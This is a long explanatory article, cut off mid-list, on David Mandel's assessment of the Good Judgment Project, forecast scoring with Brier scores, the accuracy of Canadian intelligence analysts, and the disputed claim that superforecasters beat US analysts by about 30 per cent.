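# David R. Mandel on the Good Judgment Project and the claims made for superforecasting

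## The forecasting tournament, the superforecasters and how forecasts are scored

The Good Judgment Project (GJP), a university research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won a geopolitical forecasting competition that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probability forecasts on questions about elections, wars, epidemics and prices, and the most accurate became known as "superforecasters". Their success persuaded many readers that well-organised amateurs can forecast better than professional intelligence analysts. David R. Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Defence Research and Development Canada, has spent years measuring how accurate such analysts are.

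Mandel works inside a defence organisation and scores the forecasts that analysts wrote into real reports, since those are what government readers receive. Before turning to tournaments, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and found that they struggled to beat even simple statistical models. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) conceded that this earlier study had promised its experts anonymity and had given them little reason to do their best. A tournament measures how well people forecast at their best, rather than in the routine work that Mandel scores.

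### The ACE tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sponsored the tournament through a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Matheny (2010) described the problem in a briefing for prospective bidders, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*. Intelligence forecasts were typically qualitative and came from single analysts or small groups, and nobody quantified how far analysts disagreed. IARPA's call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), also cited research in which mathematical averages of many independent judgments had consistently beaten both individual experts and groups of experts who deliberate. An unweighted average had proved hard to improve on, but recent work suggested that giving some forecasters more weight than others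 could do so.

Five teams competed. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page lists the lead contractors as the University of California, Berkeley, George Mason University, Applied Research Associates, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory and Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group. The GJP held its contract through the universities of Pennsylvania and California. Tetlock and colleagues credit the rival programmes with discoveries that include a 2013 paper, which Mandel co-authored, on correcting probabilities that do not add up and then averaging them.

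IARPA's programme manager set the same questions for every team, about 100 a year, though teams could nominate some. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, count more than 500 events and over a million GJP forecasts across the four years. One question was whether China would have a serious outbreak of H5N1 bird flu during 2012, defined as at least 20 infections and five casualties. Another asked, "Who will win the January 2012 Taiwan Presidential election?" According to Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 150 of the 199 questions in the first two years had a yes-or-no answer. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, with a range of two to 418 days. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, writes that the selection favoured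 questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 per cent.

Each team pooled its volunteers' judgments and sent the result every day to an independent evaluator, who scored it once the outcome was known. Daily scoring rewarded teams for reaching the right answer early. The benchmark was the unweighted average of forecasts from a separate group, and IARPA wanted teams to beat it by 20 per cent in the first year, 35 in the second and 50 in the third. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, reports that after two years the GJP was about 70 per cent ahead of the benchmark, a larger improvement than the other four teams managed between them. IARPA then stopped funding the other teams, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. GJP researchers later wrote that they had won in all four years, but in the last two they had no other university team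 to beat.

### The Brier score, calibration and discrimination

IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability forecast and what happened. Let *f* be the forecast probability, and let *o* equal 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. For a single forecast,

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.9 to an event that then happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The GJP's researchers used an older convention, which adds up the squared differences for every possible answer, including "no". The same forecast then scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If the event had not happened, the two scores would have been 0.81 and 1.62. Lower is better under both conventions, and on yes-or-no questions the older one always gives double the score. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 under the newer convention and 0.5 under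 the older one.

Anyone comparing studies has to check which convention each one uses, because published work sometimes mixes the two. Mellers and colleagues, for example, state the two-sided formula in their 2019 chapter and apply it to a 60 per cent forecast that Bashar al-Assad would stay in power. They print scores of 0.16 if he stays and 0.36 if he goes, but the formula gives 0.32 and 0.72.

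The score suits a contest because forecasters who exaggerate or hedge worsen their expected score. If someone believes the chance of an event is *q* but reports *f*, their expected one-sided score is *q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*², which is smallest, and therefore best, when *f* = *q*.

A Brier score mixes two skills. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a forecaster gives 75 per cent, about 75 per cent should occur. Discrimination, which GJP papers often call resolution, is the ability to separate events that occur from events that do not. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, use a standard decomposition:

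Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *nₖ*(*fₖ* − *ōₖ*)² − (1/*N*) Σ *nₖ*(*ōₖ* − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *nₖ* is the number of forecasts with probability *fₖ*, *ōₖ* is the share of the events in that group that occurred, and *ō* is the share of all events that occurred. The first term is calibration error, and the second is discrimination, which lowers the score. The last term depends only on the questions. In the invented example below, three people forecast the same ten events, five of which occur, so the last term is 0.25 for each person.

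| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) | Brier score (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% for all ten events | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 60% for the five that occur, 40% for the five that do not | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Carla | 80% for five events, of which four occur; 20% for five, of which one occurs | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her reader learns nothing from her forecasts. Ben sorts the events without error but is underconfident: his probabilities are too close to 50 per cent, since every event he rates at 60 per cent happens. Carla has the same Brier score as Ben for different reasons. A reader who knows Ben's habit can move his 60s up and his 40s down to get a much better forecast, but no such adjustment would make Anna's forecasts informative. Underconfidence like Ben's comes up again in Mandel's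 studies of Canadian analysts.

### How the GJP won

The GJP's claim to have learned something about forecasting rests largely on experiments it ran inside the competition. It recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, and began the first year with 2,246 people. They were amateurs in that forecasting was not their job, but they were not representative of the public. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. The GJP paid those who answered enough questions $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy.

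Mellers and colleagues describe the design in their 2014 paper. In the first year the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to one of two kinds of training or to none. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market, where participants trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. The more successful training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. For the second year the GJP kept that training and the teams. It also put the first superforecasters, who were the 60 best performers of the first year (roughly the top 2 per cent), into five elite teams of twelve.

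The second-year scores, on the two-sided scale and for questions that stayed open at least a month, were as follows.

| Group | Forecasts made in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

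Training helped people who worked alone by 8 or 9 per cent, but its effect within teams was inconsistent. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that a training module of less than an hour produced gains of 6 to 11 per cent over the control condition across all four years. Teamwork made a larger difference than training. The superforecasters were much more accurate than the other groups, and did about as well in a question's first week as untrained people working alone did in its last. Effort explains some of their lead, since they made 7.8 predictions per question and members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Frequent updating is unlikely to explain all of it, because the lead was already large in the first week. The superforecasters were also better calibrated than the other groups, but Mellers and colleagues attribute much of their advantage to discrimination.

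The GJP submitted pooled forecasts to IARPA, and the pooling contributed much of their accuracy. The algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It then "extremized" the result, pushing it away from 50 per cent. In a simplified version without the weights, the algorithm converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the geometric mean of the odds, raises it to a power *a* estimated from past data, and converts the result back to a probability. A pooled forecast of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 2.33. With *a* at about 2.6, the odds rise to 9 and the forecast to 0.9.

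The reason for extremizing is that forecasters may have different evidence. If a hundred people all say 70 per cent after reading the same article, 70 per cent is the right summary. But if each of them has a different piece of good evidence, the group knows more than any member, and a simple average is underconfident. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports results that fit this account. Forecasts pooled from people who worked alone needed heavy extremizing, those from ordinary teams needed less, and those from superforecaster teams, whose members shared what they found, needed none.

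Tetlock and colleagues roughly estimated gains of about 10 per cent each from recruiting and keeping better forecasters, from training, and from teams and markets, and a further 35 per cent from using the extremizing algorithm instead of unweighted averaging. These percentages have different baselines, so they cannot be added together. With the methods combined, 86.2 per cent of all daily pooled forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent. The pooled forecasts outperformed the control group's simple average by 60 per cent and the other teams by 40 per cent. The largest estimated gain from a single method came from a statistical procedure, which is easy to forget when accounts of the tournament focus on gifted individuals.

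Researchers outside the project have also found that averaging helps. Using data released by IARPA (2017), Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami (2023) reanalysed 382 yes-or-no questions in *Compromising improves forecasting* and found that a team's average forecast had a lower error than its members' individual forecasts in every time window they examined. The GJP's other methods seem to have worked largely in a similar way, by reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. Mellers and colleagues had expected training to work mainly by reducing bias, and were surprised when noise reduction accounted for more than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and elite teams in a later statistical model.

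### What people infer from the victory

People commonly infer from all this that some people forecast reliably better than others, that these people beat professional analysts, and that intelligence agencies should therefore adopt the GJP's methods.

There is good evidence for lasting differences in skill. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. The comparison adjusted for the difficulty of the questions each person chose. Kokotajlo cites a correlation of 0.65 between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next, and reports that about 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from year to year, both higher than luck alone would produce.

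It is harder to establish how much of the superforecasters' margin came from talent. The researchers chose the top 2 per cent as the cutoff, and a review on the blog Slate Star Codex rightly warned against treating the people above it as a naturally distinct group. The GJP also gave them a flattering title and able colleagues when it selected them, and Tetlock and colleagues listed as an open question how well they would have done without the title. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters are partly found and partly made.

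The claim that superforecasters beat professional analysts is disputed. The GJP's victory over the other university teams doesn't show whether they do, because all the teams used volunteers they had recruited. The often-repeated lead of about 30 per cent comes from a separate comparison with analysts who traded on a classified prediction market.

The case for adopting the methods is also disputed, but it depends less on that comparison than people tend to assume. Training and pooling might help even analysts who already forecast well, and a clear win over analysts on ACE questions would not show that the methods suit the questions agencies have to answer. IARPA recognised part of this problem in 2010, when it told bidders to recruit volunteers who resembled analysts, warned that methods that depended on a particular group of forecasters would probably not transfer, and planned to try the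 winning software on analysts in the programme's final year.

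## How accurate Canadian analysts were, and what easy questions and short horizons explain

To tell whether amateurs forecast better than intelligence analysts, we need to know how accurate the analysts are. But most intelligence reports express uncertainty in words, and few agencies go back to record what happened. One division of the Canadian government kept both the probabilities and the outcomes, so in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) were able to score 1,514 forecasts from real reports.

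### Scoring forecasts from real reports

Alan Barnes ran the division, which covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat in Canada's Privy Council Office. He had given his analysts a fixed vocabulary in which "very unlikely", for instance, meant 1 in 10 and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10. Analysts recorded the numbers in internal versions of their reports, but readers elsewhere in government saw only the words. Barnes was already tracking how the forecasts turned out when he met Mandel, who writes in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that he offered to do the statistical analysis.

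The reports dated from March 2005 to December 2011 and contained 3,881 judgments by 15 analysts. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and the rest were explanations of events or conditional forecasts ("if X happens, then Y"). Analysts had attached numbers to 1,943 of the unconditional forecasts. The others used words such as "could" or "might", which the division considered too vague to translate into numbers.

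Two outside experts then established what had happened, which was harder than settling a tournament question. For example, one analyst had judged it almost certain that distrust between a country and a group would keep their relationship from becoming "a stronger alliance", and that can't be settled by counting infections or votes. The experts reached a clear yes or no in 1,562 cases and agreed on 90 per cent of the 50 forecasts that both coded. Mandel and Barnes dropped another 48 cases that were team forecasts or had incomplete data.

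Of the remaining forecasts, 94 per cent pointed the right way. The average one-sided Brier score was 0.074, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50 per cent. In the decomposition from the previous section, it breaks down as

0.016 (calibration error) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (the questions) = 0.074

The calibration error corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The discrimination figure means the forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variance in outcomes. The best forecasters in *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's earlier study, explained about 20 per cent.

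Senior analysts, who generally had more than four years' experience, were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Mandel and Barnes measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had been given a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Senior analysts scored 0.951 and junior analysts 0.909. Tetlock had found no benefit from experience among his political experts.

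The omitted cases do not seem to explain these results. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes included the forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, and to 0.097 when they counted each vague "could" or "might" as 50 per cent. In *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2014), Mandel, Barnes and Richards also found good calibration and discrimination in 1,422 Canadian forecasts.

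The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They were most underconfident on the forecasts that the outside experts rated as harder or more important to policymakers, whereas people are usually overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious when a mistake would have serious consequences, because they have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers.

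Underconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes extremized the forecasts as the GJP did, using an exponent of 2.2, which turns 75 per cent into about 92. They then rounded each result to the nearest point on the division's own scale, so that 75 became 90 and 90 became 100. This cut the typical calibration gap from 12.7 points to 4.6. However, they chose the exponent using the same forecasts they tested it on, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying the method. Policymakers who already read the division's forecasts as too timid would also need to know about the change, or they would adjust forecasts that had already been corrected.

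### Tetlock and Mellers's reply

In *Judging political judgment*, published in the same journal, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the study but worried about "apple-orange comparisons" with Tetlock's earlier work. The experts in that work had often forecast five years or more ahead, whereas 59 per cent of the Canadian forecasts had horizons under six months and 96 per cent under a year. Mandel and Barnes had found no significant difference in discrimination between forecasts shorter and longer than six months, but because so few forecasts went beyond a year, that result is little evidence of how well the analysts would forecast five years ahead.

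Tetlock and Mellers also pointed to accountability. Tetlock's experts forecast anonymously, whereas the analysts had to answer for what they wrote. Mandel and Barnes had already offered the same explanation. If accountability leads analysts to forecast more carefully, their accuracy is still real and benefits the people who read their reports.

The disagreement is about how difficult the questions were. A weather forecaster can get a good Brier score more easily in Phoenix, where the weather varies little, than in St Louis. Over half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts gave a probability of 0 or 10 per cent to something that did not happen, or 90 or 100 per cent to something that did. Tetlock and Mellers inferred that the analysts had faced questions they could answer almost perfectly. The outside experts had classed 55 per cent of the questions as "harder",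 but Tetlock and Mellers asked what they were harder than. The experts had also rated difficulty after the event, when hindsight can make an outcome look obvious. These are good reasons to distrust the ratings, but they don't show that the questions were easy, because skill could also produce a large share of near-perfect scores.

An invented example shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Suppose the evidence justifies 95 per cent confidence in the likelier outcome of an easy question and 70 per cent for a hard one. Dana always gives those probabilities. Eli is worse on both kinds of question, giving 85 per cent on easy ones and 50 per cent on hard ones. Dana's expected score is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475 on an easy question and 0.21 on a hard one. Their expected averages on two sets of 100 questions are as follows.

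| Forecaster | 80 easy and 20 hard questions | 20 easy and 80 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.080 | 0.178 |
| Eli | 0.096 | 0.212 |

Dana beats Eli on both sets, but comparing Eli's score on the easier set with Dana's on the harder one would make Eli look better. Dana's skill is the same on both sets, yet on the easier one her score is less than half what it was and the share of her forecasts that point the right way rises from 75 to 90 per cent. For the same reason, the analysts' 94 per cent does not show that they were better than the GJP, for which Tetlock and colleagues reported 86.2 per cent.

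The decomposition doesn't solve the problem, because its last term depends on how often events occur, not on how predictable they are. If the likelier answer is "no" for half the questions of each kind, that term is 0.25 for both sets. Dana's forecasts then explain 68 per cent of the variance on the easier set and 29 per cent on the harder one. Easier questions could therefore account for much of the gap between the Canadian analysts' 76 per cent and the 20 per cent in Tetlock's study, though an invented example cannot show that they did.

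In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017, in print 2018), Mandel and Barnes used a larger sample to test whether easy topics were the main reason for the good results. They examined 3,622 forecasts and could translate the wording of 2,013 into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. Mandel and Barnes argued that if easy topics were the main reason, accuracy should fall among the key judgments, the most authoritative statements in a report, but it did not. Forecasts of at least 95 per cent or at most 5 per cent, which analysts presumably reserve for the easiest questions, should also have discriminated best, but they discriminated less well than the others. Even when Mandel and Barnes gave a probability of 50 per cent to each of the 1,609 forecasts they could not translate, the full set did much better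 than various kinds of guesswork.

These tests are evidence against the idea that many near-certain forecasts inflated the average. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that the whole set of questions was fairly easy. Key judgments may matter more to readers without being harder to get right. A moderate probability is also an unreliable sign of a hard question, because the analysts were underconfident and may have given 75 per cent to events that a more confident forecaster would have called almost certain. Having other people forecast the same questions before the outcomes are known would be more informative.

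Tetlock and Mellers added that the Brier score, in their own research too, treats overprediction and underprediction as equally bad, although governments usually suffer more from missing a disaster than from a false alarm. A forecaster whose only mistake was to miss World War III could have an excellent average score. The score also ignores near misses. For example, a forecaster who thought Chinese and Japanese forces were unlikely to have a fatal clash by a certain date gets a good score even if a nervous junior officer almost started one.

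In their reply, they also wrote that over similar horizons the GJP's best teams "achieved Brier scores similar to those of Canadian analysts", but they gave no figures. Readers of the later claims about superforecasters tend to overlook this comparison. The superforecasters' second-year scores in the previous section, halved to match the one-sided scale, run from about 0.125 in a question's first week to 0.035 in its last, and the analysts' 0.074 falls between them. But superforecasters could update until a question closed, and the two groups answered different questions, so similar scores are poor evidence of equal skill.

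Tetlock and Mellers conceded that Tetlock's earlier study had not established that analysts are "incorrigibly miscalibrated". They added that neither the Canadian study nor the GJP's research had shown that analysts are typically well calibrated, and called for a much wider sample of forecasters, organisations, questions and time frames. They seem right, since 15 analysts in one division are too few to represent a profession.

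Mandel was cautious too. In Policy Options he noted that the analysts had far surpassed even the best statistical models in Tetlock's study, but he thought the two studies differed in too many ways for quick explanations. He was "skeptical of overconfident assertions on both sides", meaning those that declared a clear victory for the intelligence community and those that explained the good results away. He did not mention Tetlock and Mellers's reply. He was surer of the practical lesson that managers can keep score of their analysts' forecasts.

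### The tournament's questions and longer horizons

People also often object that the ACE tournament used easy questions and short horizons. They include Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, and Tetlock and Mellers themselves. Mandel does not make these objections in either of his 2014 accounts of the Canadian study. Mandel and Barnes cite the tournament only as evidence that teamwork helps, and Mandel does not mention it in his magazine article.

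In 2022 Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to estimate extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the programme was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments and had never aimed to estimate such risks. It therefore needed questions that would settle soon enough to give forecasters feedback. The questions also had to be moderately difficult, preferably with probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent. Almost nobody can do better than chance at predicting whether the stock market will rise tomorrow, and almost everybody can predict that a nuclear war will not kill 100 million people tomorrow, so neither question would separate good forecasters from bad ones.

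The reply is persuasive about the programme's purpose. In it, Tetlock and his co-authors acknowledge that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the GJP's methods to help less as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested the methods on extreme risks. Question selection also affects the comparison with Canadian analysts, because the tournament tried to exclude near-certainties, while the analysts had to write about whatever their readers needed to know. If the tournament's questions were harder as a result, similar Brier scores would overstate the analysts' skill relative to that of the tournament's forecasters.

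The same paper responds to the complaint about equal penalties by having forecasters supply probabilities and policymakers decide how high a probability must be before they act. In the paper's rough illustration, a government that wanted to catch 84 per cent of the events that occur would raise a false alarm for 50 per cent of non-events if it relied on superforecasters, and for 67 per cent if it relied on ordinary forecasters.

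The tournament offers some evidence about horizons of up to about a year. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that superforecasters looking 400 days ahead did about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 80 days ahead. The average question closed in far less than 400 days, so the 400-day result is probably based on few questions.

To study longer horizons, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* covers forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group had also judged whether borders would change or regions secede. The researchers counted people as specialists if the topic was central to their professional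 work. The one-sided Brier scores were as follows.

| Topic and horizon | Share of events that occurred | Always forecasting no change | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border change, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
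| Border change, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border change, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell over longer horizons for both nuclear proliferation and border change, but error grew 2.5 times as fast for border change, where specialists had no advantage. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reported that the proliferation specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25. For border change it fell from 0.86 to 0.75. They suggest that countries acquire nuclear weapons through a fairly regular process that specialists can learn, while borders change for too many different local reasons.

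Short horizons do not by themselves explain the Canadian analysts' good scores, because the topic can matter more than the horizon. Proliferation specialists looking 25 years ahead had a better Brier score (0.05) than Canadian analysts looking mostly less than a year ahead (0.074). Most countries on the list never declared themselves nuclear powers, and many of the specialists' forecasts were easy.

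The study is small, and its authors chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and their scale had no options between 0 and 10 per cent, so 65 per cent of their answers were zero. The authors' best guess is that the good results reflect both easy questions and unusually able forecasters. Tetlock and Mellers saw much the same uncertainty about question difficulty and forecaster skill in the Canadian data. The forecasts predate the GJP, so they cannot show how superforecasters would do over such periods.

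A 2026 dispute over whether artificial intelligence has caught up with superforecasters also involves comparisons across different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, runs a benchmark called ForecastBench. In July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on questions that the newer systems never answered. The institute therefore adjusts Brier scores for difficulty, which, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gives less credit for success on easy questions and smaller penalties for failure on hard ones. Hatch, writing for Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' services,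 objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that only a contest on the same questions at the same time can settle the matter. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and updated little. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. The closest recent contest on shared questions used professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus, not Good Judgment's superforecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten of them beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant.

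## Whether tournament forecasters beat intelligence analysts

Superforecasters and intelligence analysts answered the same questions in a contest, but nobody scored the superforecasters separately, so the contest did not directly test the claim that they beat analysts by about 30 per cent. The analysts also took part as traders in a prediction market, which is not how they normally forecast. Mandel has examined whether that market was any more accurate than the reports that analysts write.

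### The source of the 30 per cent claim

David Ignatius made the figure public on 1 November 2013 in *More Chatter Than Needed*, a Washington Post column criticising the US National Security Agency for collecting ever more data without sound judgment. He wrote that the top forecasters had "performed about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts", although the analysts could read intercepted messages. He attributed the finding to an unnamed participant in the project and did not say which questions or scores it was based on.

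People usually cite a later study for the claim, an unpublished 2015 paper in which Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and three co-authors compared the GJP with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), where US analysts traded on a classified network. The paper covers 139 questions from the third year of the ACE tournament (autumn 2013 to early summer 2014). *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), gives average Brier scores of 0.23 for the ICPM and 0.15 for the GJP's most accurate method. (Arb is a research consultancy, and the other two names are online usernames.) The GJP's lead, calculated from the unrounded scores, was 34.7 per cent.

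That lead came from a method that pooled the forecasts of ordinary participants and superforecasters, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler explained for Good Judgment Inc after Arb's review appeared. The method weighted forecasts by past accuracy, so superforecasters may have had more influence than their share of the pool, but Goldstein and his colleagues had no pool made up only of superforecasters. The company also conceded that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion on this point.

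Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer an indirect argument instead. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the method that had beaten the ICPM a year earlier. This makes it plausible that a superforecaster market would have beaten the ICPM. But the two results come from different years and different questions, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that the methods were equally accurate.

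The source of Ignatius's number is also unclear. When his column appeared, fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's 139 questions had closed. The company suggests he may have seen results from the second year, but it does not know.

The stronger version of the claim nevertheless spread, including to a paper that Mandel and Tetlock wrote with three colleagues. That paper, *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), reported that Goldstein's team had found superforecasters roughly 30 per cent more accurate than US analysts on the same questions. The sentence is background in a paper about laboratory tasks, so it is weak evidence that Mandel had looked closely at the comparison. *Superforecasters*, Karvetski's 2021 white paper for Good Judgment Inc, also gave superforecasters a lead of over 30 per cent. Tetlock was more careful in a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, where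 he says that the GJP beat "a prediction market inside the intelligence community".

A looser version of the claim still appears in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026), submitted to a journal in January 2026. Martin cites Goldstein and Good Judgment Inc for the statement that the GJP was more accurate than professional analysts with classified information. This version is an improvement because it gives no percentage and credits the GJP's methods rather than superforecasters, but it does not mention the market.

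### How much the pooling method explains

Arb's main objection is that the two sides combined their forecasts differently. Analysts influenced the ICPM's price by trading, whereas the GJP's algorithm weighted and extremized probabilities that people had stated directly. The GJP's best algorithms were more accurate than the ICPM, but its own prediction market was only about as accurate, and the simple average of its forecasts was notably worse.

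The draw is the most informative of these results about the forecasters themselves, because both sides used a market. It is still an imperfect test of skill, because markets work less well when few people trade, and Arb suspects that trading on the ICPM was thin. Christian Ruhl and his co-authors wrote in a white paper, which he quoted in a comment on the review by technicalities and colleagues, that a classified market needs technical correctives to produce sensible prices because it must restrict who takes part.

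*Are markets more accurate than polls* gives some reason to think the analysts would have done better if an algorithm had pooled their stated probabilities. Participants in that experiment had to state a probability before each trade, so the researchers could compare pooling with market prices using the same people. The pooled probabilities were at least as accurate. However, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found markets and pooled team forecasts statistically tied, while small elite crowds beat larger ones. Pooling therefore probably explains part of the GJP's lead, as Arb concludes, but better forecasters may explain some of it too. Nobody knows how much each contributed, because nobody has compared the GJP's pool with a similar pool of analysts.

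Goldstein and his colleagues had other explanations, according to Tim Oliver, another commenter on the review. The GJP paid its forecasters, and analysts may have trusted some information too much because it was secret.

The comparison could also have made the GJP look better than it was, because the researchers picked its best method after seeing the results, which tends to favour a lucky one. They replied that several other GJP methods came within 2 per cent of it, so the choice probably made little difference.

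The other detail is the scoring rule, which averaged a question's daily Brier scores over the days it stayed open. A question about whether an event will happen by a deadline closes as soon as it happens, so if it happens early, the forecasts made just before it count for a large share of the average. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening on the first day and otherwise never happens, in which case the question stays open for 100 days. The first-day forecast with the best expected score is about 92 per cent. Real questions would seldom reward exaggeration that much, and the suggestion is only that the rule could have affected the GJP's stated forecasts. It should not have affected either market, since both rewarded traders under a different rule.

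### The market and ordinary analysis

Even if the GJP clearly beat the ICPM, that would not show that it beats ordinary intelligence analysis. Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* that the ICPM had thousands of participants, several hundred of whom traded often. Participants traded with points instead of money, and the price of a share served as the market's probability. Mandel (2019), commenting on that study in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, listed several ways in which trading differs from an analyst's usual work.

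| | On the ICPM | In ordinary analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Traders choose them | Managers usually assign or help shape them |
| Timing | Traders decide when to forecast and update | Policymakers need answers quickly, and analysts may have no chance to update |
| Feedback | Traders learn clearly whether they were right | Analysts seldom get such clear feedback |
| People | Analysts who like forecasting, and may be better at it, select themselves | Analysts forecast as part of their job |
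| Format | Numbers | Mostly words |
| Accountability | Weaker | Much stronger |

Most of these differences should help the market, but accountability could help or hurt it, as the Canadian study suggested. Mandel adds that the usual contrast between a wise crowd and a lone expert is misleading, because colleagues and managers review intelligence reports before anyone outside reads them.

We also cannot assume that ICPM prices reflected expert opinion. Ruhl points out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble.

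Mandel disputes Stastny and Lehner's study, which appears to show that the ICPM beat intelligence reports. If it did, and the GJP beat the ICPM, readers might conclude that the GJP would have beaten the reports by even more.

### What Stastny and Lehner did

Stastny and Lehner drew 99 questions from 41 reports that US agencies published between October 2012 and May 2014. Specialists from several agencies reached a consensus for each report and stated their forecasts in words. In an example the researchers invented, analysts have "moderate confidence" that a country will be at greater risk of widespread violence. The matching question is whether two groups will have a lethal confrontation, defined as one with at least 100 deaths within a week, before a certain date.

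The ICPM's administrators posted the questions on the market. Meanwhile, five experienced analysts who did not trade there read the reports. For each question, a reader gave four probabilities in a fixed order:

1. the reader's own forecast, before reading the report;
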